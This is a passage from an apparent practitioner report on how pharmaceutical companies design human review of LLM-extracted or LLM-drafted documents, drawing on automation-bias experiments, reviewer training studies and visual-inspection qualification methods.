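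Agudo and colleagues' participants often gave up good first judgements, while the radiologists kept theirs almost regardless of what the AI showed. The radiologists had more expertise to rely on, but the screens also had different defaults. Agudo and colleagues asked people to confirm or modify the AI's assessment, so its answer stood unless they changed it. In the X-ray experiment, the default was the radiologist's own answer. A company that asks for a first judgement should probably keep it as the default too, and make sure that any disagreement with the AI is followed up.

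Agudo and colleagues recommend having a third party settle disagreements between the tool and the human reviewer. Suppose a tool mislabels the seriousness of 5% of cases and a processor working alone mislabels 3%. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 77 cases in 1,000, and both will be wrong on one or two. A safety physician who spends three minutes on each disagreement will need about four hours. Some cases will mislead both the tool and the processor, so the number of shared errors is likely to be higher.

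Judging first didn't slow the radiologists down. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But for a case with 69 data points, judging every field first would mean extracting everything by hand. It makes more sense to judge first only on the few fields that need judgement, such as seriousness.

### Steps that force thought

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and replace it. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button.

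| | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Forced thinking | No AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient when the AI was wrong | 64% | 48% | Not applicable |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose the right ingredient overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forced thinking reduced the harm from wrong advice, but overall accuracy barely changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to about 67% when the AI was right.

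With a better tool, forced thinking could lower overall accuracy. If the AI were wrong only 2% of the time and the effects stayed the same, forced thinking would raise overall accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points on the wrong outputs and lower it by about 5 on the right ones. A processor who has the doctor's letter can look up the answer, so she would probably lose less accuracy. Still, forced thinking seems most useful where missing an error does far more harm than rejecting a correct output.

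People may also dislike these steps. Buçinca and colleagues expected that the better a design prevented over-reliance, the less people would like it. Fogliato and colleagues, citing this work, write that forcing functions reduce trust in AI assistants and willingness to work with them. In their own study, radiologists who judged each image before seeing the AI's results found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% for those who saw the results at once. The first group also gave the AI a lower rating for making them faster (2.5 versus 4.2 on a seven-point scale), although both groups worked at about the same speed. A reviewer who finds a step pointless may start clicking through it without thinking.

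The dermatology experiment described earlier included two similar steps, a first answer without the LLM and a rating of the LLM's sources. No group worked without these steps, so the experiment can't show whether they helped.

An on-screen warning takes almost no effort to add. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings reduced how much people adopted an AI's bias. It found no evidence that this effect depended on whether the AI's errors were false alarms or misses. But the participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical task, and may not have cared which kind of error they made. A warning about a tool's typical misses might work differently for a safety professional, who knows that a missed death is worse than a false alarm.

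The type of forcing step also affects how long the review takes. A 30-second wait for each of 69 data points would add about 35 minutes to a case, more than the 20 minutes that the pilot's tool saved. For extracted data, it would be better to have the processor click on the sentence in the letter that supports a value. That takes a few seconds and requires her to find the sentence.

### What the reviewer has on the screen

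Each extracted value, such as "admitted on 4 March", should appear next to the sentence it came from. The pilot used highlights in the source, which mark only what the tool found. If the tool missed a pregnancy on page 3, a processor who reads only the highlights will miss it too.

Marks on a screen can also change people's judgement. In the X-ray experiment, a red triangle appeared next to every finding for which the AI's confidence was at least 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's results with the image reported 20% of the findings just below that threshold and 48% of those just above it. After adjustment for the AI's confidence, the triangle was associated with a rise of 24 percentage points in the share of findings they reported, and 11 points for radiologists who had judged the image before seeing the AI's results. A green tick next to high-confidence values could well have a similar effect,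 so a company should test such marks before adding them.

The sentence next to a value must also support exactly that value. *Confident but unsupported*, a study of LLMs that assess liver injury from medicines, points out that an answer can cite valid records and still overstate indirect evidence. An LLM may also treat a lack of evidence as reassurance. During case intake, this would mean recording "not hospitalised" because the doctor did not mention a hospital.

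The form should offer "yes", "no" and "not stated", and accept "no" only if a sentence in the source supports it. For seriousness criteria, "not stated" should prompt a question to the doctor.

To find omissions, the processor needs a list of required content that someone wrote without looking at the AI's output. She reads the letter and answers the questions on the list before she opens the extracted fields. The questions ask whether the patient died, was hospitalized or was pregnant, what other medicines the patient was taking, and whether the patient stopped the suspected medicine and what happened then. Eight questions at 20 seconds each take less than three minutes. The list can't cover everything, so it should end with a question about anything else in the letter that is relevant to the patient's safety.

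Software should handle the questions that a fixed rule can decide. Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* that guardrails in drug safety must absolutely prevent a defined set of "never events". The term comes from hospitals, where it means an error that medical organisations consider wholly preventable and unacceptable.

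A company could apply this to medicine names by requiring every medicine in the output to appear in the source, and vice versa. Suppose the letter lists methotrexate and ibuprofen. The software holds the case if the tool writes "metolazone", which isn't in the letter, or leaves out ibuprofen. But these checks don't help if the tool lists both medicines and marks the wrong one as the suspected cause. "Never" can only apply to errors defined precisely enough for software to find. A misspelt name in the letter will cause a false alarm, which a person has to resolve.

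*Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a systematic review, describes Hakim and colleagues' work as a position paper, so their work is better support for the goal than for any claim about how often guardrails succeed. The review suggests that narrow tasks, such as finding labelling errors, may be more practical for LLMs than drug-safety reasoning without human involvement, because people can check the results against a structured reference. By that reasoning, a company should start with fields that have one clear answer in the source.

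Matching patient identities is a good candidate for a fixed rule. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* cites a test in which six LLMs used health-record software 1.2 million times and frequently failed to notice that patient identities didn't match. A rule can compare the birth date and initials on every page. The paper's title indicates that the risk remaining under rule-based supervision depends on both the model and how people deploy it. A company that replaces the model should therefore retest its rules, even if it hasn't changed them.

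### Time, workload and the freedom to reject

The pilot's estimated time saving implies that a case took about 51 minutes by hand and 31 with the tool. The 31 minutes allow 27 seconds per data point, including the time to open and read the documents. At that rate, a processor could complete about 14 cases in a working day of seven and a half hours.

It is safer to set targets from timed reviews in which people found a known share of the errors, and to give long or handwritten letters more time than short typed ones. Suppose a manager instead sees that most fields need no correction and sets a target of 20 cases. The processor now has 22 minutes per case, nine fewer than before. The tool already does the typing, so she will probably spend less time reading the letter. The record will still show the same number of completed checks.

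Agudo and colleagues also stress that reviewers need the skills and time to interpret the AI's output and the ability to disagree with it. They discuss RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagreed with it in only 3.2% of cases, although only 18% of the inmates it rated as high-risk went on to reoffend. An official who changes a rating needs another person to validate the change, which makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. This may not be the main reason officials agree so often, since they also don't see how inaccurate the predictions are.

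Many review forms let a reviewer accept an output with one click but require a written justification and a supervisor's approval to reject it, which gives a tired reviewer a good reason to accept. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists could explain in writing why they disagree with a confident AI on a critical finding. In a GxP review, this would put the extra work on the people who may have found an error. Asking for a supporting sentence whether the reviewer accepts or rejects the output would be fairer and make the record more useful.

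CIOMS wants safety professionals to be "empowered to challenge the system's outputs", but also to stay open to the possibility that an unexpected output is right. A company can support both by measuring false rejections without punishing individual ones. If a processor rejects a correct label and the safety physician restores it, they lose a few minutes. If a manager then penalizes the processor for the mistake, the processor may accept the next doubtful label.

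Reviewers also need a simple way to report problems with the tool, and CIOMS recommends acknowledging their reports and telling them what the investigation found. A processor who repeatedly reports the same misread date and gets no answer will probably stop reporting it.

### What to record and when to investigate

If the database keeps only the final value, nobody can tell later whether the tool was right, the reviewer corrected it, or the reviewer introduced an error. The record needs the source document, the versions of the model and its instructions, and the output exactly as the reviewer saw it, including any highlights or scores. It also needs the reviewer's name, her first judgement if she made one, the final value, the sentence that supports it, and the time.

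Reviewers should choose the reason for each change from a short list. "The source contradicts the value", "the value is missing", "nothing in the source supports the value" and "wording only" would cover most changes. Wording needs its own category so that the company doesn't count style changes as tool errors. A free-text box can hold unusual reasons, but people rarely fill in such boxes consistently enough for anyone to count the entries.

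Treating every rejection as a deviation would be unworkable. At the pilot's correction rate, 1,000 cases would produce 2,400 deviations, and reviewers would soon learn not to reject anything. When a processor corrects a wrong date before anyone uses it, the review has worked as intended, and no one has departed from the procedure.

A company should open a deviation if a wrong output got through review and affected a decision, for instance if a serious case reached the authorities late as a result. It should also open one if someone skipped a required check, used the tool outside its intended use, or used an unapproved version. The same applies if the tool's error rate goes above the limit in the company's procedure, even if reviewers caught every error.

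CAPA is appropriate when the cause of an error is likely to produce more. A changed letter template warrants it because the tool will misread the next letter as well, but a single misread smudge doesn't. The corrective action might be to fix the extraction and recheck every case from that hospital group since the change. The preventive action might be to have the software hold any letter with an unfamiliar layout.

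### A review plan for adverse-event reports

A company that extracts data from doctors' letters could combine these choices as follows.

| Data | Checked against | By whom | What stops the case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient's identity and completeness of the letter | Birth date, initials and page numbers on every page | Software; a processor resolves mismatches | A mismatch or a missing page |
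| Medicines | All medicine names in the source | Software checks the names; a processor decides which medicine the doctor suspects | A name that appears only in the source or only in the output |
| Seriousness | The letter, before the tool's label is visible | A processor; a safety physician if the processor and the tool disagree | An unsettled disagreement, or "not stated" without a question to the doctor |
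| Death, pregnancy and overdose | The whole letter, using the list of required content | A processor | An unanswered question on the list |
| Adverse event and its medical code | The doctor's own words and the current coding dictionary | A processor with training in coding | A code that isn't in the dictionary, or an event that no sentence supports |
| Dates and doses | The sentence next to each value | Software checks the order of dates; a processor checks low-confidence values and a random sample | An impossible order, such as a reaction before the first dose |
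| Reporter's contact details | The letter, for a random sample | A processor | Nothing, unless the company needs them to ask a question |

A company should start by having people check every extraction, as in the pilot, and switch to sampling for dates and contact details only when its own results justify it. CIOMS expects a risk assessment for any process with no human involvement.

The pilot also removed personal details from the documents before extraction. With this setup, the software has to compare identities before those details are removed.

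The review step should allow some variation in medical coding. CIOMS notes that the standard dictionary, MedDRA, may contain more than one acceptable term for the same words. If a doctor writes "itchy red skin", two experienced coders may choose different terms. The processor should reject a code that changes the medical meaning, but accept one that preserves it, even if she would have chosen a different term.

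In an invented example, a doctor's three-page letter describes a woman who developed a rash and swollen lips after her second dose of an antibiotic. The hospital "kept her in overnight". She also takes a medicine for epilepsy, and on page 3 the doctor mentions that she is ten weeks pregnant. The tool extracts the rash, the swelling and the antibiotic, and labels the case non-serious.

The software holds the case at once because the epilepsy medicine appears only in the letter. The processor adds it, then finds the pregnancy while working through the list of required content. She judges the case serious because of the night in hospital, and only then sees that the tool labelled it non-serious. The disagreement goes to the safety physician, who confirms her judgement. The record now contains the tool's three errors, each with the sentence that exposed it. It contains no deviation because she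 corrected all three before the case went any further.

If page 3 had been missing from the scan, the list wouldn't have led her to the pregnancy. A page-number check would have stopped the case before she opened it, provided the doctor's letter had page numbers.

Some findings should lead to action on more than one case. If a reviewer or an auditor discovers that a pregnancy or a death was missed, the company should have people check that field in every new case and look back through the cases already processed. If the tool's performance stays below the limit, the options CIOMS gives include retraining the model or withdrawing it.

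A company can realistically withdraw the tool only if it can manage without it, and CIOMS recommends covering tool failures in the business continuity plan. At the pilot's speeds, ten processors who can handle a day's cases with the tool would need about six more colleagues to handle them by hand. Without those colleagues, cases would queue, and the department would have to decide which to process first without the tool's seriousness labels.

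## What training changes

The review plan for adverse-event reports depends on processors who judge seriousness before they see the tool's label and who read beyond the highlighted passages. A company can prepare them with three kinds of training. A general course explains how language models work, including why they produce plausible but unsupported sentences. A lesson on a specific tool covers where that tool fails. In training on the check itself, the reviewer opens the batch record and the machine's log and compares them with the draft.

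The evidence that training protects against wrong output is weakest for general courses. It is better for practice with a tool's failures, but such practice seems to protect mainly against the kind of failure people practised on. Knowing how to do the check also isn't enough to make people do it.

### General courses on AI

In a randomised trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues tested physicians who had already taken such a course (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The 20-hour course covered what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Afterwards, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had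 inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

Assessors who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning. Physicians averaged 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the faulty set, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. If the three faulty cases accounted for the whole adjusted difference, reasoning scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

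Some of that gap reflects the benefit of correct advice, which the comparison group had, rather than automation bias. A physician who rejected a wrong recommendation and worked alone would still tend to score lower than a colleague who was shown the right answer. The trial also had no untrained group, so the course may have prevented an even larger loss, but it clearly didn't make the physicians immune to automation bias. A company can put its engineers through a similar course, perhaps to meet Article 4 of the EU AI Act, and still not know whether they would notice an invented air-monitoring result.

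Short general warnings can change what people do. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 people, in which warnings about AI cut the effect of an LLM's political persuasion by 48%. Trust in generative AI fell by less than one point on a 100-point scale, a drop that could be due to chance. Unlike GxP reviewers, however, the participants had no record to check, and many political questions have no right answer. Such warnings may raise a reviewer's threshold for accepting AI output without improving their ability to tell right output from wrong.

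More specific advice doesn't always lead to better decisions either. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people with little chatbot experience ranked items for survival scenarios, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final one. Everyone watched a video about AI literacy and sycophancy, after which one group learned five general prompting tips and the other learned five tips against sycophancy, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for evidence.

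After the sycophancy training, GPT-4o was much less likely to put people's wrong items at the same rank as they had (the odds were about a quarter of those in the other group). But it repeated people's wrong items about as often as before, and the final rankings didn't improve detectably. An engineer who tells the tool that she suspects operator error may well get that answer back, so leaving her theory out of the prompt is a sensible habit, but she still needs to check the maintenance log.

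Results with students also conflict. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI-literacy intervention improved how students regulated their use of an LLM in a science task. It cites a 2025 preprint by Aru reporting that a short intervention did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations.

Adding a cue at the moment of decision may help more than a course alone. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half of them also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, which the researchers derived from three LLMs of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (the plausible range was 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic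 light gave physicians information about each case, so the trial doesn't show that just a reminder to be careful would work. The light also wouldn't help with errors that all three models share.

### Practice with a tool that fails

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared being told about an automated aid's failures with experiencing them. The 23 participants, all engineering students, supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, the aid raised an alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair. The students first spent four hours learning to find and fix faults by hand. They were also told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it.

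The participants then practised with the aid on ten faults. It worked perfectly for one group and missed two faults for the other. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed two of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last one.

| Error in the test | Students with a warning only | Students who had also seen misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
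| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Carried out the wrong repair after the false diagnosis | About three quarters | About three quarters |

The first real miss was enough for the students who had only been warned to catch up. Each group had only about a dozen people, so the percentages are rough, but the difference at the first miss is too large to attribute to chance.

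Students who had learned in training that the alarm could miss faults were not protected against the false diagnosis. They still trusted the diagnoses, which had all been right in training. On the first nine faults, they looked at about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. Those who later caught the false diagnosis had looked at 89%, and those who accepted it had looked at 49%. All the students had practised diagnosing faults by hand. About a fifth of those who made the wrong repair had looked at every reading that could have refuted the diagnosis.

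An earlier experiment from the same laboratory, summarised by Bahner and colleagues, instead exposed trainees to false diagnoses. These trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had received only a warning, but they didn't look at the system any more closely when the aid indicated no fault. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's training, described earlier, also reduced only one kind of error.

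So a course that shows engineers ten invented sentences may make them better at finding invented sentences without making them better at noticing when a draft leaves out an opened barrier. Practice needs to include both inventions and omissions. We can only guess how well the spacecraft result carries over to documents, because an alarm that doesn't sound differs from a missing sentence, even if neither gives the reviewer anything to react to.

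Practice in which the tool never fails is unlikely to help. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice can't overcome complacency. The students who received only a warning had practised on as many faults as the others. A training day that uses only correct drafts may be worse than no training.

### Teaching where the tool goes wrong

In this research, onboarding means teaching people, before they start, which cases an AI handles well and which it handles badly. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm to find groups of cases in which people relied on an AI too much or too little. An LLM then described each group in a phrase, such as "highway at night without cars".

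In each lesson, a participant judged one case with the AI's output available and learned whether she and the AI had been right. She then read a description of the group of cases, how accurate people and the AI were on it, and whether to use the AI for those cases. At the end, she repeated the lessons she had got wrong.

The first task was to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs, with about 50 people in each condition.

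| Condition | Accuracy | Used the AI's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 79.0% | |
| Person alone | 78.5% | |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 16.5% |
| Practice and feedback, no descriptions | 80.4% | 24.4% |
| Full lessons | 82.6% | 25.5% |

Only the full lessons gave a statistically significant improvement over working with the AI untrained. Describing the pattern may therefore matter, although the shorter version also used groups found by a different algorithm. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, participants had to work out the patterns themselves, and only half got them right. The full lessons also led people to use the AI more, so good training doesn't have to make people more suspicious of it.

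The lessons did not improve accuracy on the second task, which used exam questions with answers from GPT-3.5. Accuracy was 75.0% without lessons and 74.4% with them. People working without the AI got only 52.8% right, so someone who had learned to distrust GPT-3.5 on a subject often couldn't answer the question herself. When Mozannar and colleagues skipped the lessons and displayed advice to use or ignore the AI next to each question, accuracy was 69.8% and answers took about six seconds longer. The drop in accuracy could be chance, but it is a reason to test on-screen advice before relying on it.

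Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for the cause of the failure on exam questions. They judge whether a failure pattern is worth teaching by two numbers:

coverage = errors that fit the pattern ÷ all errors

error ratio = errors that fit the pattern ÷ correct outputs that fit the pattern

A pattern with low coverage rarely helps, and one with a low error ratio mostly raises false alarms. Stringham and colleagues mainly used a minimum error ratio of 0.5, or at least one wrong output for every two right ones. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five such patterns, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2%, so a user who had learned it perfectly would still have had no specific warning about almost 89% of GPT-4o's errors. Users may have less to learn from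 this kind of training as tools improve.

Such patterns existed for the exam questions too, so a lack of them doesn't explain the failure. One likely reason is that automatic methods, including the one Mozannar and colleagues used, were unreliable at finding patterns the researchers already knew about. The other is the choice of measure. The lessons helped when Stringham and colleagues asked people to predict whether the LLM would get a question right, even though the lessons hadn't raised the accuracy of people working with the LLM.

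An engineer who knows that a draft is likely to be wrong can usually find out what is right from the batch record in front of her. Someone facing an exam question outside her field is less able to do this. That is a reason to expect onboarding to help more in document review, but none of these experiments tested it there.

### Reviewers who become too suspicious

Training can also make people too suspicious. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) discusses an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which repeated training to recognise AI-generated images made people more inclined to call any image synthetic. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because the training contained no real images. A single short lesson tested in the 2025 paper improved people's judgement without making them more sceptical of real images.

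*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes studies in which clinicians' trust dropped sharply after they saw an AI err, even though its performance was within the expected range. Practice on real failures could cause the same drop in trust in a reviewer who is never told how often the tool is right.

Suppose a reviewer catches half of a tool's wrong classifications and wrongly rejects 5% of the correct ones. She then takes a course that shows her only errors. Afterward she is no better at telling correct classifications from wrong ones, but she rejects more readily, so she catches 70% of the wrong ones and wrongly rejects 13% of the correct ones. Among 1,000 classifications with 20 errors, she now finds 14 errors instead of 10 and rejects about 127 correct classifications instead of 49. The course would look successful to a trainer who counted only the errors she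 found.

The obvious precaution is to include plenty of correct drafts in the practice set and tell people when they reject one. The trainer should also give them the tool's actual error rate, so that they don't estimate it from one spectacular hallucination.

### What US rules require of a reviewer's training

Under 21 CFR 211.25, everyone who makes, processes, packs or holds a drug product must have the education, training and experience, or a combination of them, to do their assigned job. Training must cover the operations they perform and the GMP rules that apply to those operations. Qualified people must give the GMP training on a continuing basis, often enough for staff to stay familiar with the rules. Supervisors must also be suitably qualified, and the company must have enough qualified staff.

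The rule doesn't mention AI, but on a natural reading, an engineer who reviews AI-drafted deviation reports is performing a particular operation, and a general course on language models doesn't train her in it. Twenty years of writing deviation reports qualify her to judge their content but give her no practice in reviewing a fluent draft in which one sentence describes a measurement that nobody took.

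*Stewardship Over Automation*, a commentary on the Purolea letter, applies the rule similarly. It recommends training that builds on reviewers' knowledge of quality work by teaching them a tool's limits, such as how it handles unusual cases that its training data barely covered. It also predicts that people experienced in detecting AI errors will be scarce, as people who could investigate digital data-integrity problems once were.

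This is one commentator's interpretation, and FDA hasn't explained how 211.25 applies to people who review AI output. A company that follows the stricter reading should also plan for the staffing requirement. If only one engineer at a site is trained on the drafting tool, the site has to write its reports by hand while she is on holiday.

### A curriculum for one drafting tool

If a site uses an LLM to draft the description of events in deviation reports, the first training course could take seven hours, with a shorter one after each model change.

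| Part | What the reviewer does | Time | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended use | Sorts ten requests into permitted and not permitted | 30 minutes | Professional judgement |
| Failure library | Learns the tool's main error patterns from real drafts | 1 hour | Experiments with mixed results |
| Cases with feedback | Checks 16 drafts against complete records | 4 hours | Experiments on other tasks, mostly with students or laypeople |
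| Subject knowledge | Lists what a report must contain before opening the draft | 1 hour, plus earlier experience on the line | Experts often do better in experiments; the exercise rests on professional judgement |
| Rejecting a draft | Rejects one in a practice copy of the system | 30 minutes | Professional judgement |
| Model change | Repeats the library and the cases with new material | Half a day | Experiments show that error patterns differ between models; the retraining rests on professional judgement |

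**Intended use.** Some of the ten requests should look harmless. The tool may describe the stoppage from the batch record, but it may not propose a root cause or translate an operator's notes from Polish, because the site never tested it for those tasks. They remain outside the intended use even if the tool does them well.

The easiest source of examples for a failure library is the record of reviewers' corrections, but it contains only the errors that reviewers already catch. To find the others, the site needs experts to check a sample of approved drafts again from the source records. The sample has to include the drafts that turn out to be right so that the site can calculate an error rate. For example, if experts check 500 drafts and find errors in 80, the error rate is 16%.

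| Pattern | Drafts with an error | Correct drafts | Coverage | Error ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The stoppage crosses midnight | 12 | 18 | 15% | 0.67 |
| The operator opened the barrier | 24 | 40 | 30% | 0.60 |
| The draft is longer than one page | 60 | 240 | 75% | 0.25 |

The first two patterns are worth teaching. The third covers most of the errors only because it covers most of the drafts, and an engineer can't act on "be careful with long drafts". Where a missed error could harm patients, the site might also teach patterns with a much lower error ratio, as Stringham and colleagues suggest for fields such as medical diagnosis. At least 55% of the errors fit neither of the first two patterns, and the trainer should tell people this figure so they don't relax when a draft fits neither.

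**Cases with feedback.** Of the 16 drafts, eight could be correct. Of the rest, three leave out a fact, two contain an invented statement, two give a wrong time or category, and one accurately summarises an incomplete set of records. The reviewer gets the full file and 15 minutes for each draft, and commits to a decision before the trainer responds. The trainer then points to the record entry that shows whether the draft is correct. If she changed a correct draft, the trainer explains why the original was acceptable.

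Half of these drafts are wrong, compared with 16% in the site's own sample. Reviewers should know this. Otherwise, they may return to work expecting far too many errors, or find so few in the first week that they stop looking.

Reviewers need subject knowledge to notice what an AI-generated report leaves out. Before reading the report, the reviewer reads the batch record and lists what the report has to mention. In the filling-line case, her list should include the opened barrier and the air-monitoring results for that night. A newcomer who doesn't know that an opened barrier can let contamination into the filling area has no reason to list either, and an hour in a classroom won't make up for that. It would be reasonable to require several months of work on the line before the course.

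Expertise only partly protects reviewers against AI errors. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with laypeople on tutoring decisions. When the AI suggested a wrong label, the tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and the laypeople 75.5%. Experienced engineers should therefore do the practice cases too.

Reviewers need to know when to correct a draft and when to reject it. If a draft gives one wrong time, the reviewer corrects it and records the reason. If she finds two invented statements, she could reject the draft and write the description from the records, since a text with two inventions may well contain a third. If someone used the tool outside its intended use, she rejects the result however good it looks and reports the departure from the procedure. The limit of two is arbitrary, but a fixed limit saves her from arguing about it on a busy evening. Rejecting a draft once in a practice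 copy of the system also shows her whether it takes one minute or twenty.

A new model can make the library obsolete. If it handles midnight correctly but confuses two filling lines with similar names, trained reviewers will look for the wrong errors. Before the switch, the site could run the 80 files that produced faulty drafts through the new model, along with 80 that produced correct ones. The first set shows which errors have gone, and the second gives a first look at new ones. At 20 minutes a draft, checking all 160 takes experts about 53 hours. If the site can't spare that time before the switch, it can keep the old version, or it can have engineers check every sentence of the new drafts and drop the old patterns from the course until it knows which ones still apply.

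## How to show that reviewers know the limits of the tool

An engineer has completed the seven-hour course on the drafting tool, and an inspector asks how the site knows she can review the tool's drafts. Her certificate shows only that she took the course. The site could offer five kinds of evidence, listed from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves unproved |
| --- | --- | --- |
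| Attendance record | She was there | That she learned anything |
| Signed procedure | She received the rules and agreed to follow them | That she understood them |
| Quiz | She knows the rules and the tool's typical errors | That she would notice an error in a draft |
| Test with known errors | She can find such errors when she knows it is a test | That she looks as hard on an ordinary day |
| Results from live work | She finds errors under ordinary conditions | That she would find very rare errors, or those that every checker misses |

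The first two take very little work, and a company needs them anyway, but they don't distinguish a reviewer who catches every error from one who catches none. A quiz can identify people who don't know that the tool isn't approved for root causes, but people who do know may still miss a root cause in the last line of a draft. The physicians in Pakistan had all finished a 20-hour course on LLMs, and wrong recommendations still lowered their scores.

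Clause 3.3 of draft Annex 22 would require some companies to monitor an operator's performance as they would for any other manual process. Companies already test how well people detect defects in a manual GMP process, the visual inspection of injectable medicines.

### Defect kits for vial inspectors

Companies inspect every container of an injectable medicine for particles, cracks and other defects, often by eye. The United States Pharmacopeia (USP) guidance *〈1790〉 Visual Inspection of Injections* calls this a probabilistic process. An inspector may reject a vial with a short fibre in it one day and pass the same vial the next. Her chance of seeing the fibre depends on its size, shape, colour and density, and on the product and container, so the company has to measure that chance.

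Inspectors of injectable products qualify on a kit of good and defective units. Shabushnig (2022), in *Visual Inspection of Injectable Products*, describes a typical kit as 300 to 500 units, 30 to 50 of them defective. New inspectors train for about two weeks, then must pass the kit three times in a row at normal working speed. They may wrongly reject at most 5% of the good units. This limit is necessary because, as *The Role of Visual Inspection in the Release of Parenterals* points out, raising the chance of detection also raises the number of false rejections. Inspectors qualify separately for each family of products, such as clear solutions and freeze-dried powders. They requalify at least once a year, usually with a single round, and Shabushnig also recommends requalifying after three to six months away from the work.

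Experts disagree on whether to test people when they are tired. Shabushnig, who chaired the USP's expert panel on visual inspection, recommends testing at the end of a shift. Posset, Krumbein and colleagues doubt that this works, because people whose job depends on an exam are too nervous to be tired (*Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use*, 2025). If they are right, even a well-designed test overstates how well people inspect at the end of a normal shift.

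### The Knapp method

Some defects are so faint that good inspectors often miss them, and it would be unfair to fail a newcomer for missing one. Knapp and Kushner published a solution in 1980. Qualified inspectors examine every unit in the kit many times, and the company calculates how often they reject each one. Units that they reject at least 70% of the time form the reject zone. Those they reject less than 30% of the time form the accept zone, and the others are in a grey zone between the two. With invented figures, five of the units might look like this:

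| Unit | Rejections in 50 inspections | Rejection rate | Zone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cracked neck | 49 | 98% | Reject |
| Glass particle | 42 | 84% | Reject |
| Short fibre | 35 | 70% | Reject |
| Faint speck | 24 | 48% | Grey |
| Sound vial | 1 | 2% | Accept |

The reject zone efficiency is the average rejection rate in the reject zone, here (98 + 84 + 70) / 3 = 84%. If a new inspector examines the kit ten times and rejects these three units 10, 8 and 6 times, her efficiency is 24 out of 30, or 80%, close to the group's.

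An inspector has about an even chance of rejecting a unit at the 70% limit twice in a row (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), and only about a one-in-three chance of rejecting it in all three qualifying rounds. A company that failed people for missing such a unit once would therefore fail most of its good inspectors. Posset and colleagues recommend treating critical defects more strictly, and say a new inspector should find them without exception.

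Posset and colleagues also use the method to compare people with inspection machines, and each inspects the kit at least ten times. They credit Knapp with the finding that at most 25% of the units in a kit should be defective. In practice, about 10% are, so that people don't get into the habit of rejecting units.

These texts are mostly recommendations. *New Ph. Eur. Developments in the Visual Inspection of Injectables* describes the USP chapter as non-binding, along with its European counterpart, chapter 5.17.2, which was planned to cover the qualification of manual inspection. The European chapter has since come into force, according to the news item *European Pharmacopoeia*. FDA's *Inspection of Injectable Products for Visible Particulates* (2021) is a draft. As reproduced by GMP Platform, it recommends that quality assurance staff prepare and approve the test set, and that manufacturers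 build up libraries of defective units.

### Where documents differ from vials

In *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP* (Pharmaceutical Online), independent consultant Ulrich Köllisch cites visual inspection as a precedent for validating LLM systems, because GMP already has statistical methods for processes that vary. The same methods can help qualify the people who review LLM output, but reviewing documents raises several problems that inspecting vials doesn't.

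The most obvious difference is time. Inspectors check three or four vials a minute, so a kit of 300 takes up to 100 minutes. If a draft deviation report takes 15 minutes to review, 300 of them would take 75 hours.

An inspector can go through the same kit of vials ten times because one vial looks much like the next, but an engineer who has found the opened barrier in a draft will remember it the second time. A site could instead have ten engineers review the same drafts once each and count how many find each error. This gives only a rough estimate. If seven of ten find an error, the true share among similar engineers could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

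An inspector can see the defects in a vial, but an engineer needs the source records to find a fact missing from a draft, so a kit of documents has to include those records. Experts also have to agree beforehand on what each draft should have contained, and the site should leave out any draft they can't agree on.

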